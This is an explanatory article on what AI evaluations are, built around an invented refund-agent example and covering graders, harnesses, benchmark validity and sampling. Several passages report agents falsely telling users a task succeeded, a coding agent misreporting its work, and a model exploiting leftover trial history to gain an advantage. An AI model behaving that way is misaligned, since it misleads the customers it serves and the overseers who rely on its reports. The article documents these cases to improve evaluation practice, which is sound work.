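# What an AI evaluation is: structured, repeatable judgements of model behaviour

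## What an AI evaluation is and what it is made of

An AI evaluation, or "eval", is a test of how an artificial intelligence system behaves, in which people give it chosen tasks and judge the results by stated criteria. Companies run evaluations before they release a product or move it to a newer model. Government institutes and independent testers run them to learn what a system can do and what harm it might cause. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

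In an invented example, an online shop uses a customer-support agent, which is software in which a language model reads a customer's message, looks up the order and refunds the money without a person stepping in. A member of staff tries it three times, asking for refunds on a broken kettle, a jacket that does not fit and a parcel that never came. Each reply is quick and polite and confirms the refund, and she calls the agent good.

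She knows much less than she thinks. She read the replies but never opened the payment records, so she cannot tell whether any money moved. All three requests were legitimate, so she doesn't know what the agent does when a customer has no right to a refund. Nobody wrote down what "good" meant, and a stricter colleague might have failed the same three answers. When the engineers change the agent next month, she will have nothing to compare the new version with. Even the three successes are weaker evidence than they look. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate still passes three attempts in a row about 42% of the time. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* calls her method "vibe-based evals" and advises against it.

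### The working definition

An AI evaluation is a structured, repeatable set of judgement calls about what an AI system does, which people make to understand and improve the system. Some published definitions cover only a set of tasks, while others cover the whole activity of testing. Each part of the definition here adds something that was missing from the three tries.

"Structured" means that the team settles the tasks, criteria and procedure before the run, so that the tester can't shift her idea of a good answer to suit the one in front of her. But people find out what they want partly by reading what the system produces. *AI Evals*, a guide on hamel.dev that grew out of a course for engineers and product managers, gives the example of a support agent that passes refund requests to a human, as the policy requires. The team might notice how frustrating this is for the customer only after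 reading several conversations. The guide calls this change in criteria "criteria drift" and advises against writing a detailed rubric before looking at examples. A team can follow this advice and keep the evaluation structured if it changes the criteria only between runs and gives the new criteria a new version number. Scores from before and after such a change don't measure quite the same thing, so a fair comparison has to grade both versions of the agent by the new criteria.

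"Repeatable" means that another person, or the same person next month, can follow the same procedure and compare the new score with the first, even if the two differ. This requires detailed records. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to keep the full logs, along with the model's version and provider, the exact version of the evaluation code, the prompts and the scoring settings.

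Evaluations involve judgement calls even when a computer does the grading. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) uses medical examples to distinguish results that need interpretation from those that don't. A program can check the arithmetic of a dose against a preset rule, but deciding whether a doctor's note captured what mattered in a visit requires interpreting the evidence. The preset rule also reflects a person's judgement. For example, someone had to decide that a one-cent error matters before a database query could automatically fail every refund that is a cent off.

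An evaluation is meant to help people understand and improve a system, which distinguishes it from a score that nobody acts on. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) describes a cycle in which a team specifies what it wants, measures how and when the system falls short, and uses the errors to change the system or the evaluation itself. Running the same evaluation again then gives evidence on whether the change helped.

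### Language models, agents and varying answers

A language model is a program that takes in some text, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from written rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers train such a model on billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it whenever it makes mistakes. The shop therefore supplies its refund policy as text next to the customer's message, rather than as code, and has to test the model to find out whether it follows the policy.

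The same message can lead to different answers because the model chooses each token partly at random. If it gives "refund" a probability of 70% and "replacement" 30%, it will choose "replacement" in about three conversations out of ten. Engineers can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable token, but in practice the answers still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is and affects the order in which the sums run.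 When two tokens are almost equally probable, the resulting rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

A language model by itself only produces text. Engineers make it an agent by adding software that turns some of that text into actions. When the model requests a tool in an agreed format, the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final reply. The software is called the *harness*, or scaffold. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk with seven tools that look up the customer, the order and the policy, check eligibility, issue a refund, pass the case to a human and send a reply. The invented shop's agent has the same tools. Its steps depend on one another, so a wrong order number in the second step can make every later step wrong.

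### From one refund request to a pass rate

Suppose the shop now builds a proper evaluation. All its numbers are illustrative. The team writes 100 *tasks*, each of them a single test case. In one, a customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived cracked eleven days ago and asks for the money back. Along with that message the task contains a test copy of the order database, the agent's tools and three conditions for success:

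- the database ends with exactly one refund on that order, of $64;
- the agent checked eligibility before it issued the refund;
- the final reply gives the right amount and promises nothing that the shop does not offer.

Each condition is a *criterion*. One attempt at the task is a *trial*. Software resets the database before each trial because leftover data from one attempt can help or hurt the next. For example, Anthropic noticed its own model gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by looking through the saved history of earlier trials. When the agent finishes, the full record of its messages, tool calls and their results is the *transcript*, and the final state of the database is the *outcome*. A *grader* applies the criteria. Code can check the first two, but the third requires a person or another language model. Under the shop's rule, a trial passes only if it meets all three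 criteria.

The agent attempts the kettle task five times and passes four. It fails the fifth trial because it pays the right sum without checking eligibility. Five trials on each of the 100 tasks produce 500 transcripts and 500 grades. Of those grades, 410 are passes, so the *pass rate* is 82%.

The transcript and the outcome need separate attention because they can conflict. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message reads "Your flight has been booked". The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 published runs of eight models on a benchmark of simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service that checks the final state of the environment. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with a message that falsely claimed success. That is 36% of the failures and about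 one in sixteen of all runs. In retail, the setting closest to the shop, 47% of failures ended this way. In telecom only 3% did, perhaps because the simulated customer could check the result independently, though one such setting can't establish the cause. Advani classified the closing messages by searching for typical phrases, which is a rough method, but the results matched hand-assigned labels for 91.5% of the 200 messages checked.

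Coding agents produce the same gap. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every finding, although the page still requested only 100.

The team cannot grade the database alone and ignore the transcript, as the fifth kettle trial shows. The refund and the reply were both right, but the agent had skipped a step that protects the shop from fraud. Mohammadi planted faults of this sort in clean runs. A language model that graded only the request and the final reply flagged the faulty runs no more often than the clean ones they came from, because the replies were identical. When the same model was given the whole transcript and told to check each step, it caught every fault that left the reply unchanged and raised no false alarm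 in 100 clean runs.

An agent can also leave the database correct but send the customer a false message. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines a run in which the agent told a simulated customer, a grieving widower, that his $771 booking was confirmed, but he ended the conversation before the agent could make the booking. The benchmark recorded a success because his existing reservation was unchanged, as the test required. Only someone reading the transcript would have found the fault, which lay partly in the test.

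### The score belongs to model and harness together

The 82% applies to the shop's whole agent: the language model, the instructions and policy text the shop gives it, the tools, and the code that decides what to do when a tool fails or a conversation grows too long. Changing any of these may change the number. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks in one harness and 55.4% in another.

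Some gaps of this size may be chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that most such comparisons rest on a single run of each combination. They tested seven models in three widely used harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the result of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same combination. No harness was best across the models, but some pairings did differ. With one model, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below its two rivals, apparently because it did not continue answers that had hit a length limit. With another model, it scored 14 points above one of those rivals. This variation is a stronger reason to name both the model and the harness than a uniform advantage would be, because readers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points. A model's score in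 one harness is a poor guide to its score in another.

### Where the judgement calls fall

People made decisions at six points on the way to the shop's 82%, and other reasonable people could have decided differently at each.

An evaluation's *construct* is the abstract quality it is meant to measure. The shop chose the correct handling of refund requests, but it could have chosen how customers feel afterwards. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science puts the reason for the evaluation first, because everything from the choice of tasks to the reporting of results depends on it.

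They chose which tasks represent that behaviour. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) contains six refund and order-support tasks, most of which are traps: a goodwill credit that no available tool can issue, two customer accounts that look alike, a large refund that needs Finance approval when no such approval exists. An agent that handles routine refunds well, such as one for a cracked kettle, could do badly on all six.

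They decided what counts as a pass. In another of those six tasks, the company's instructions forbid the agent to admit that it has refused a refund and require it to say that Finance has the request, although nobody has sent it there. The benchmark fails a reply that follows these instructions. This is easy to defend, since the customer would otherwise wait for an answer that nobody is preparing, but a grader who put obedience to the operator first would pass the reply. Results also depend on the score required to pass. On *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a test of agents that build web pages, the average success rate falls from 58.22% to 44.89% when the required score on the criteria rises from 0.75 to 0.90, with no change in the agents' work. A criterion can also be too narrow to accept a good answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole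 in the policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

An evaluation's designers choose who grades the model's outputs. hamel.dev recommends a single expert who knows the users and has the final say on quality. If a language model does the grading, the choice of model can affect the grades. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that such judges were 96.5% accurate on average in a classification task, but switching judges could shift leniency by as much as 56.1 percentage points.

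The shop chose to combine the grades by calculating the share of trials the agent passed, which was 82%. Suppose the agent passed all five trials on only 60 of the 100 tasks. A team that cares about consistency could then report 60% from the same 500 grades, and both figures would be correct.

Finally, someone has to decide what score is good enough. A score of 82% may be enough if a member of staff approves every refund before it is paid, but 90 failed trials in 500 probably rule the agent out if it issues refunds on its own. The right threshold also depends on the kind of task. According to hamel.dev, a team that passes 100% of its evaluations is probably not testing hard enough, and a 70% pass rate may be more informative. Anthropic, however, expects nearly 100% on tasks that check whether an agent can still do what it did before. The shop should decide which kind its 100 tasks are before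 the run, because 82% is a reasonable start on hard new tasks but a cause for concern on tasks the agent used to get right.

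## Which activities count as evaluations

The shop gave its agent 100 tasks, which could count as 100 evaluations, three or one, depending on the definition.

Anthropic describes an eval as a test in which someone gives an AI an input and applies grading logic to the output. Taken literally, this makes each of the shop's 100 tasks an eval and the whole collection an "evaluation suite". In their hamel.dev guide, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar define evaluation as "the systematic measurement of quality" and have each eval check one behaviour, so the shop would have three evals, one for each criterion. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model", so the shop would have one. It adds in a footnote that others often call such a set a benchmark and use "evaluation" only for the whole activity of testing.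 A company that says it ran twelve evaluations therefore tells people little unless it explains what it counted.

The definitions also differ in what they leave out. Anthropic's includes grading but not repetition or any purpose beyond measuring success, so one question with one automatic check would satisfy it. The Network's includes tasks but not grading, so on its own it would cover tasks that nobody scores, although the same guide gives detailed advice on scoring. Husain and Shankar's is broad enough to include human review and experiments on live users, but "quality" is an odd word for what tests of dangerous abilities measure, such as whether a model can answer questions about making nerve agents.

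OpenAI defines evals as "structured tests for measuring a model's performance". This definition covers dangerous skills as well as useful ones but doesn't specify who decides what good performance is. OpenAI notes that people also use "evals" for standard scoring formulas such as ROUGE, which measures how much wording a text shares with a reference text. Under the working definition, such a formula is only a tool, and the evaluation begins when someone applies it to a system's answers.

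The broadest definition comes from software engineering. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) takes it from a 2017 international vocabulary standard, which defines evaluation as systematically determining how far something meets its specified criteria. Because this definition doesn't include tasks, a team could satisfy it by reading an agent's design documents, whereas the working definition requires judgements about what the system does.

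US government documents often group test, evaluation, verification and validation together as TEVV. In engineering, verification usually means checking a system against its specification, and validation means checking that it serves its intended use. The shop would verify that its agent follows the written refund policy and validate that an agent following this policy gives customers and the shop what they need. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026, draft AI 200-2) uses the combined term for work that provides evidence that a system can meet people's goals while keeping harm low. It gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. As in a decathlon, the system goes through several events, which produce data on whatever the organisation wants to measure.

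The boundaries between the four words are still unsettled. Clear definitions were the first aim in NIST's 2025 outline for a TEVV standard, and when NIST announced AI 200-2 in August 2026, it was still asking the public how to define all four. The comment period closed on 6 October 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

### Measuring and judging worth

The software vocabulary that Holmes and colleagues quote also defines evaluation as an action that "assesses the value of something". This is different from measuring, because the shop can know that its agent passed 410 of 500 trials and still not know whether to use it.

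The philosopher Michael Scriven, who helped to make evaluation a field of study, described how an evaluator reaches a verdict. She chooses *criteria*, the qualities that make a thing of this kind good, and sets *standards*, the level required on each. She then measures *performance* and compares it with the standards. Finally, in a step called *synthesis*, she combines the results into an overall verdict. Suppose the shop decides that an agent must pass 95% of trials before it may pay refunds without a person's approval (an invented standard, like the shop's other numbers). Because the agent passed only 82%, it may prepare refunds, but a member of staff must approve them.

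Synthesis is the hardest step to defend because criteria can conflict. If the shop averaged its three criteria, a good reply could make up for a skipped fraud check. Under its actual rule, a trial that misses any criterion fails. The shop can't find out which rule is right by running more trials, because the choice depends on what it cares about. Scriven also distinguished merit, how good something is of its kind, from worth, its value to particular people in their situation. An excellent refund agent has merit, but it is worth little to a shop that handles three refunds a month.

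Anthropic, OpenAI, and Husain and Shankar all define evaluation as measurement. The working definition refers to judgement calls, which include both measuring performance and deciding whether it is good enough. These overlap, because the 82% score already depends on the shop's rule for passing a trial. The distinction is still useful, because people can be wrong about how many trials passed, while a disagreement about the 95% standard may only reflect different priorities. The working definition could blur this distinction, but the shop can mostly preserve it by reporting the score, the pass rule and the standard separately, so that readers with different priorities can apply their own standard.

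### Tests that lead to a decision

In 1967 Scriven named two purposes of evaluation. A *formative* evaluation helps people improve something they are still working on. A *summative* evaluation helps them make a decision about it, for example whether to buy, release or drop it. Robert Stake, another evaluation theorist, compared the first to a cook tasting the soup and the second to the guests tasting it.

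The shop can use the same 500 trials for both. Its engineers read the 90 failures to find out what to fix, and its manager uses the 82% pass rate to decide whether the agent can work alone. But if the engineers adjust the agent until it passes these tasks, the manager needs new tasks before she can trust the next score.

According to the working definition, people evaluate a system "to understand and improve" it. Taken strictly, this excludes much summative work. A regulator may test a model only to decide whether to allow it, and a buyer may compare agents from two suppliers and reject one without ever telling that supplier why. Yet NIST lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Holmes and colleagues describe a hypothetical rail operator considering a third-party tool that ranks job applicants. Its managers want to know whether the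 tool saves time or creates rework, and whether staff rely on it too much. They can run a pilot, change how recruiters use the rankings or reject the tool, all without changing the tool itself.

It seems better to require that an evaluation produce understanding of the system, and to treat improvement as the most common reason for wanting that understanding. A regulator's or buyer's test then counts as long as someone can act on what it shows about the system. Turning down a bad tool could be said to improve an operator's choice of tools, but if "improve" is that broad, it covers any use of any information and excludes nothing.

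Government tests raise the further problem of who has to know the criteria. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that on 3 August the US government had finalised a framework for evaluating advanced models, without disclosing the document or the metrics. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for information and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

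It is often sensible to keep an evaluation's tasks secret. The Network suggests keeping benchmark questions or answers private, because a model that has trained on them may score higher than it would on unseen ones. Keeping the criteria secret does more damage, because even if the officials who run the tests have a good evaluation, outsiders who don't know what it measured can't tell what a pass means.

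### Benchmarks and products, capability and propensity

A public benchmark, run and graded in the usual way, meets every part of the working definition. People make mistakes when they use its score to answer a question about something else. hamel.dev distinguishes *model benchmarks*, which compare general-purpose models on shared tasks, from *product evals*, which test one product with all its prompts, tools and code. Its example is an agent that cancels orders. A product eval might check that the agent chose the correct order and waited for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer. A high score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, is little evidence that an agent will do this, because the benchmark doesn't involve the company's systems. The invented shop could still use benchmarks to reduce a long list of models to two or three, then choose between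 them with its own 100 tasks. NIST similarly considers automated benchmarks particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says these benchmarks can't meet every objective.

Either sort of evaluation can be a *capability evaluation*, which measures what a system can do, or a *propensity evaluation*, which measures how likely it is to behave in a certain way. The shop's agent checked eligibility in four of the five kettle trials, so it clearly can, and the shop needs a propensity evaluation to find out how often it doesn't.

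Testing a model's capabilities requires different methods from testing its propensities. To find out what a model can do, testers may help it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes evaluators who adjust their prompts from run to run so that the model refuses less often or understands the task better, as part of what it calls *capability elicitation*. The same help could ruin a propensity test, since an agent reminded to check eligibility won't show how often it forgets. One success that isn't luck shows that a model has a capability, while a failure may only show that the tester wrote a bad prompt. A propensity is a rate, so measuring it takes many trials under ordinary conditions.

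### Verdicts on the hard cases

The table compares nine activities with the four parts of the working definition, with understanding as the required purpose. "Method only" means another team could repeat the procedure but would get different cases or circumstances.

| Activity | Structured | Repeatable | Judges what the AI does | Aims to understand it | Evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal trying-out | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
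| Public benchmark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preference-vote leaderboard | Partly | Method only | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
| Red-teaming | If the rules are fixed | If the rules are fixed | Yes | Yes | If the rules are fixed |
| Production monitoring | If it grades samples | Method only | If it grades samples | Yes | If it grades samples |
| A/B test | Yes | Method only | Through effects on users | Yes | Yes |
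| Randomised trial of people using AI | Yes | Method only | Through effects on users | Yes | Yes |
| Open-world evaluation | Partly | Method only | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
| Live guardrail | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Informal testing doesn't count as an evaluation, for the same reasons that the first three refund requests were weak evidence. It can still be the right way to begin. Anthropic finds that teams get surprisingly far at first on manual testing and intuition. For its own coding agent, Claude Code, it first relied on feedback from staff and outside users, then added evals for narrow behaviours such as concision, and later for harder ones such as over-engineering.

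On a preference-vote leaderboard, members of the public judge the models' answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, give Chatbot Arena as an example of pairwise comparison. Visitors see two answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Everyone follows the same procedure, but visitors choose their own prompts and decide for themselves what "better" means. The ranking is decent evidence of what these visitors prefer. It would be poor evidence of how well a model handles refunds, because voters see the replies but not the payment records.

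Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, often by trial and error. A tester might spend an afternoon trying to talk the shop's agent into refunding a stranger's order. If she succeeds, the shop learns that the fault exists but not how common it is, and if she fails, she may just have run out of ideas. Red-teaming becomes an evaluation when the shop runs a fixed list of attacks, or gives every tester the same amount of time and the same definition of success. hamel.dev advises teams to trigger an error by red-teaming at least once before they build an evaluation for it.

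Production monitoring ranges from charting response times to carefully reading real conversations. Charting response times involves no judgement of how the agent treats customers. But if the shop applies its three criteria to a random sample of conversations every night, it is running an evaluation, with a sampling rule instead of a fixed list of tasks. The scores are harder to interpret than test scores because live requests usually have no correct answer on file and the customers change from month to month. A drop in January could come from difficult gift returns rather than a worse agent.

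In an A/B test, the shop would randomly assign customers to the old or new version of its agent and compare the results. hamel.dev counts such experiments among the ways to run product evals. Anthropic lists them separately from automated evals, partly because they take days or weeks and give little indication of why one version did better. These drawbacks make the tests less useful, but the tests are still structured judgements about the agent. The choice of measure is a bigger concern, because a version that refunds everybody will probably win if the shop compares only customer satisfaction.

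Randomised trials can also compare people who have AI with people who don't. The shop could give half its human staff an AI assistant and count how many cases each group resolves correctly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines such trials as measuring the causal effect of AI access or use on an outcome. Carro and colleagues exclude studies of real-world impact from capability evaluations because such studies measure how a system's help affects people. That limit is reasonable for a framework about capability, but the trials are still evaluations because they judge a system by its effects, as an A/B test does. They are hard to repeat exactly because the developer may update the model halfway through, and people in the group without AI may use it anyway.

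These trials are often called "uplift studies", but organisations define uplift differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds that the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while the UK AI Safety Institute means the help that AI might give bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human participants. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in which "SI" stands for superintelligence, is a draft on uplift, open for comment until 22 February 2027.

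Open-world evaluations, which the Network calls an emerging field, take an agent out of the test environment and give it a long task in the real world. The shop might let its agent settle an actual dispute between a customer and a courier while staff follow every step. The shop can't rerun the same dispute for four more trials, so the result is closer to a case study than to a pass rate. It is only an anecdote unless the shop states in advance what a good settlement would be and keeps the full record, so that others can check its judgement and try the same method on another dispute.

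A guardrail is a check that runs while the customer waits and can block a reply or an action before it takes effect. For example, it might stop any refund larger than the order total. This rule is structured and repeatable, and it judges what the agent does. Only its purpose keeps it from being an evaluation, because the shop installs it to prevent a loss, whether or not anyone learns from it. The same code could grade trials in the evaluation, where engineers would study each violation as a failure. The shop can also evaluate the guardrail itself by counting how many legitimate refunds it blocks and how many bad ones it lets through.

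## Choosing tasks that represent the behaviour

"Does the agent handle refunds well?" is too vague to test. One person at the shop may be thinking of speed, another of fraud, and a third of how customers feel after a refusal. Before the team writes any tasks, it has to decide which of these it means and what it would need to see in a transcript or a database to answer yes. Otherwise, its 100 tasks will still produce a pass rate, but nobody will be able to say what the agent is good at.

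The issue here is *construct validity*, which means how well a test measures the quality that people take it to measure. Social scientists have worked on it for decades, because nobody can observe ideology or democracy directly either. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate generative AI face the same difficulty and should borrow the same method. They adapt a framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in a political science journal in 2001. It has four levels:

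- the *background concept*, which is everything people might mean by a word;
- the *systematised concept*, which is one explicit definition, including the signs to look for and how they combine;
- the *measurement instrument*, which is the code, instructions and procedures that turn those signs into values;
- the *measurements*, which are the values themselves.

Their example is a team that wants to know how much demeaning text a system produces. The background concept covers every social group and every idea of what demeans people. The team narrows it to certain groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and to certain patterns of language, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The systematised concept is the number of times these patterns occur in an output. The instrument consists of trained annotators, written guidelines and a rule for adding up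 the counts. The totals are the measurements.

The levels help people locate a mistake. Someone with a disability might object that the list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational", which is a fault in the definition. An audit might find a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total, which is a fault in the instrument, and debating the definition would not fix it.

### The four levels for the refund agent

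The shop's background concept of handling a request well includes paying the right amount, paying quickly, catching fraud, sounding kind and keeping customers. The team narrows this to three requirements, all of which the agent must meet, as under the shop's pass rule. The agent must produce the result that the written policy requires for that order, check eligibility before it moves any money, and tell the customer the truth about what it has done. The team states that it has deliberately left out speed, kindness and customer loyalty.

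The instrument consists of the database query, the check on the order of the agent's steps, the grader that reads the final reply, and the rule for combining their results. The measurements are the 500 grades and the 82% pass rate.

Writing the definition down separately leads to the same three criteria that the shop already had, but it lets people who can't read the code take part in the argument. The finance manager might ask whether an agent that passes a suspicious request to a human has succeeded. Because this is a question about the definition, she is better placed to answer it than the engineer who wrote the query. If the definition existed only in the code, she might never learn that someone had already answered her question.

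Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping whose makers gave only a broad definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to use their own ideas of what a stereotype is, for instance when deciding whether a true generalisation counts.

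### Which requests belong in the test

Even with a definition, the shop still has to choose which 100 requests to use. Wallach and colleagues recommend first stating a *population*, the full range of cases that the result should apply to, and then a *sampling design*, the method for choosing cases from it. The shop could draw at random from all the refund requests it receives in a normal quarter, or it could use only requests from people trying to cheat. A pass rate for one population is a poor guide to the other, so the better choice depends on whether the shop wants to predict ordinary service or find weaknesses.

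Sampling is harder for an agent that has not yet served any customers. The shop can't simply replay the messages customers sent to its old system, because people respond to what they have just read. A customer who wrote "No, the blue one" was answering a question that the new agent may never ask. Many teams therefore have a second language model play the customer, but they need to check that it behaves like real customers, who may be less patient or describe their problems less clearly.

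Anthropic suggests a more practical start, with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker and support queue. Early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, so even a small set can detect them. The set can show whether the agent still makes known mistakes, but not how often it fails overall, because the team chose only cases where something had gone wrong. It also misses failures that nobody reports. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund will probably write in, while one who wrongly receives $64 probably won't.

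For this reason the shop also needs tasks in which the right answer is no. Anthropic learned this when it built an evaluation of web search for its chat product. A test containing only questions that need a search would have rewarded a model for searching all the time. So the team included questions that need a search, such as what the weather is, and questions the model should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the evaluation.

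Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that half of the shop's 100 tasks come from customers who are owed a refund and half from customers who are not, while 90% of customers in live traffic are owed one. The agent passes 94% of the trials in the first half and 70% in the second, which gives the overall 82%. An agent that runs the eligibility check, ignores the result and pays everybody would score at most 50% on this balanced set. On a set that matched live traffic, it could score 90% and the shop's real agent would score about 92%, so the two would look almost equally good.

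The balanced set therefore exposes the fault better, but its 82% understates the share of live requests the agent handles correctly. Weighting the two rates, 94% and 70%, by how common each kind of request is gives an estimate of about 92%. The shop should report both rates and the mix of requests, so that a reader who expects more fraud can recalculate the estimate.

A sample can also be lopsided in ways that its makers don't notice. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and about Western places. If the shop's staff write all the tasks, the customers they invent will probably spell well and know their order numbers.

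### Wording a task so that experts agree on the answer

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. Suppose a store's policy accepts returns of "unused" items, and a customer who opened a pair of headphones and disliked the sound wants a refund. If one expert thinks opening the box counts as use and the other doesn't, the task measures whether the agent happens to agree with whoever wrote the answer.

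The shop can clarify its policy, or decide that the right result for unclear cases is to pass them to a human. It could also delete the task, but customers will keep sending unclear requests, and a test made only of clear ones will make the agent look better than it is.

The task must also tell the agent everything the grader will check. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script without specifying where to save it, even though the tests look for it in one particular place. It also describes tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that asked agents to reach a stated score. The grading required them to exceed that score, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

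A *reference solution*, a known answer that passes every check, shows that a task can be solved. For the kettle task, it could be a scripted run that looks up the order, checks eligibility, refunds $64 and sends an accurate reply. Anthropic adds that when a leading model fails a task in all 100 trials, a broken task is a more likely explanation than an incapable model.

These precautions don't catch everything. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines a benchmark of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. Each task came with a fix written by a human programmer, and three experts had reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers looked at each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.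 In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", although the description didn't mention that name and a correct fix didn't need it. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

The audit covered only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. Each of them had a reference solution that passed, but that only proves that one correct answer can pass. To find out whether others can, a team has to try several correct solutions that differ from the reference.

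### How published benchmarks define and sample

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how often researchers take this sort of care. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They used keyword searches, followed by screening by a language model and then by hand, to find 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered a set of questions about each paper.

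Most of the benchmarks (78.2%) came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned qualities with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". About 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition. Bean and colleagues recommend stating a definition even when experts disagree about it, so that readers know which meaning the score reflects.

Sampling was weaker. *Convenience sampling*, which means using whatever cases are at hand, was the only method in 12.3% of the benchmarks and part of the method in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, a mathematics exam that people take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles large numbers. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates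 or statistical tests to compare results. For most of the rest, readers had no good way to tell whether a gap between two models was larger than chance would produce.

When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This makes the 47.8% figure less reliable, because it depends on what a reviewer considers disputed. The 16.0% figure is probably more reliable, since a paper either reports an uncertainty estimate or doesn't. The review doesn't cover benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, or private product tests like the shop's.

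The shop might also be tempted to sample by convenience, by reusing the refund policy quiz it already gives new employees. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in a separate paper also titled *Position*, argue against reusing human tests like this. Test makers choose and check the questions in a psychological or educational test using a particular group of people, and the scores may mean something else outside that group. For example, many personality questionnaires include reversed questions, where agreeing lowers the score, so a language model that gives the same answer to every question can end up with an average, human-looking profile. An employee who can recite the refund policy will probably follow it too, but the shop would have to test whether the same is true of its agent.

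### Do tests with the same label agree?

Even with a sensible definition and a careful sample, a test can measure something other than what was intended. One way to check is to compare its results with those of other tests. A test has *convergent validity* if its results are similar to those of other tests of the same property, and *discriminant validity* if they are less similar to those of tests of different properties.

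Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They gave the same label, such as "reasoning" or "bias", to benchmarks whose makers described similar aims. They then ran 53 models on all the benchmarks, ranked the models on each one and calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings, which is 1 if the two are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Their main analysis used 48 of the benchmarks. They excluded four that barely separated the best models from the middling ones, and four on which the answer format had distorted the rankings.

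Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. For bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, the correlations between such benchmarks were frequently close to zero or negative, so a model near the top of one bias ranking could be near the bottom of another.

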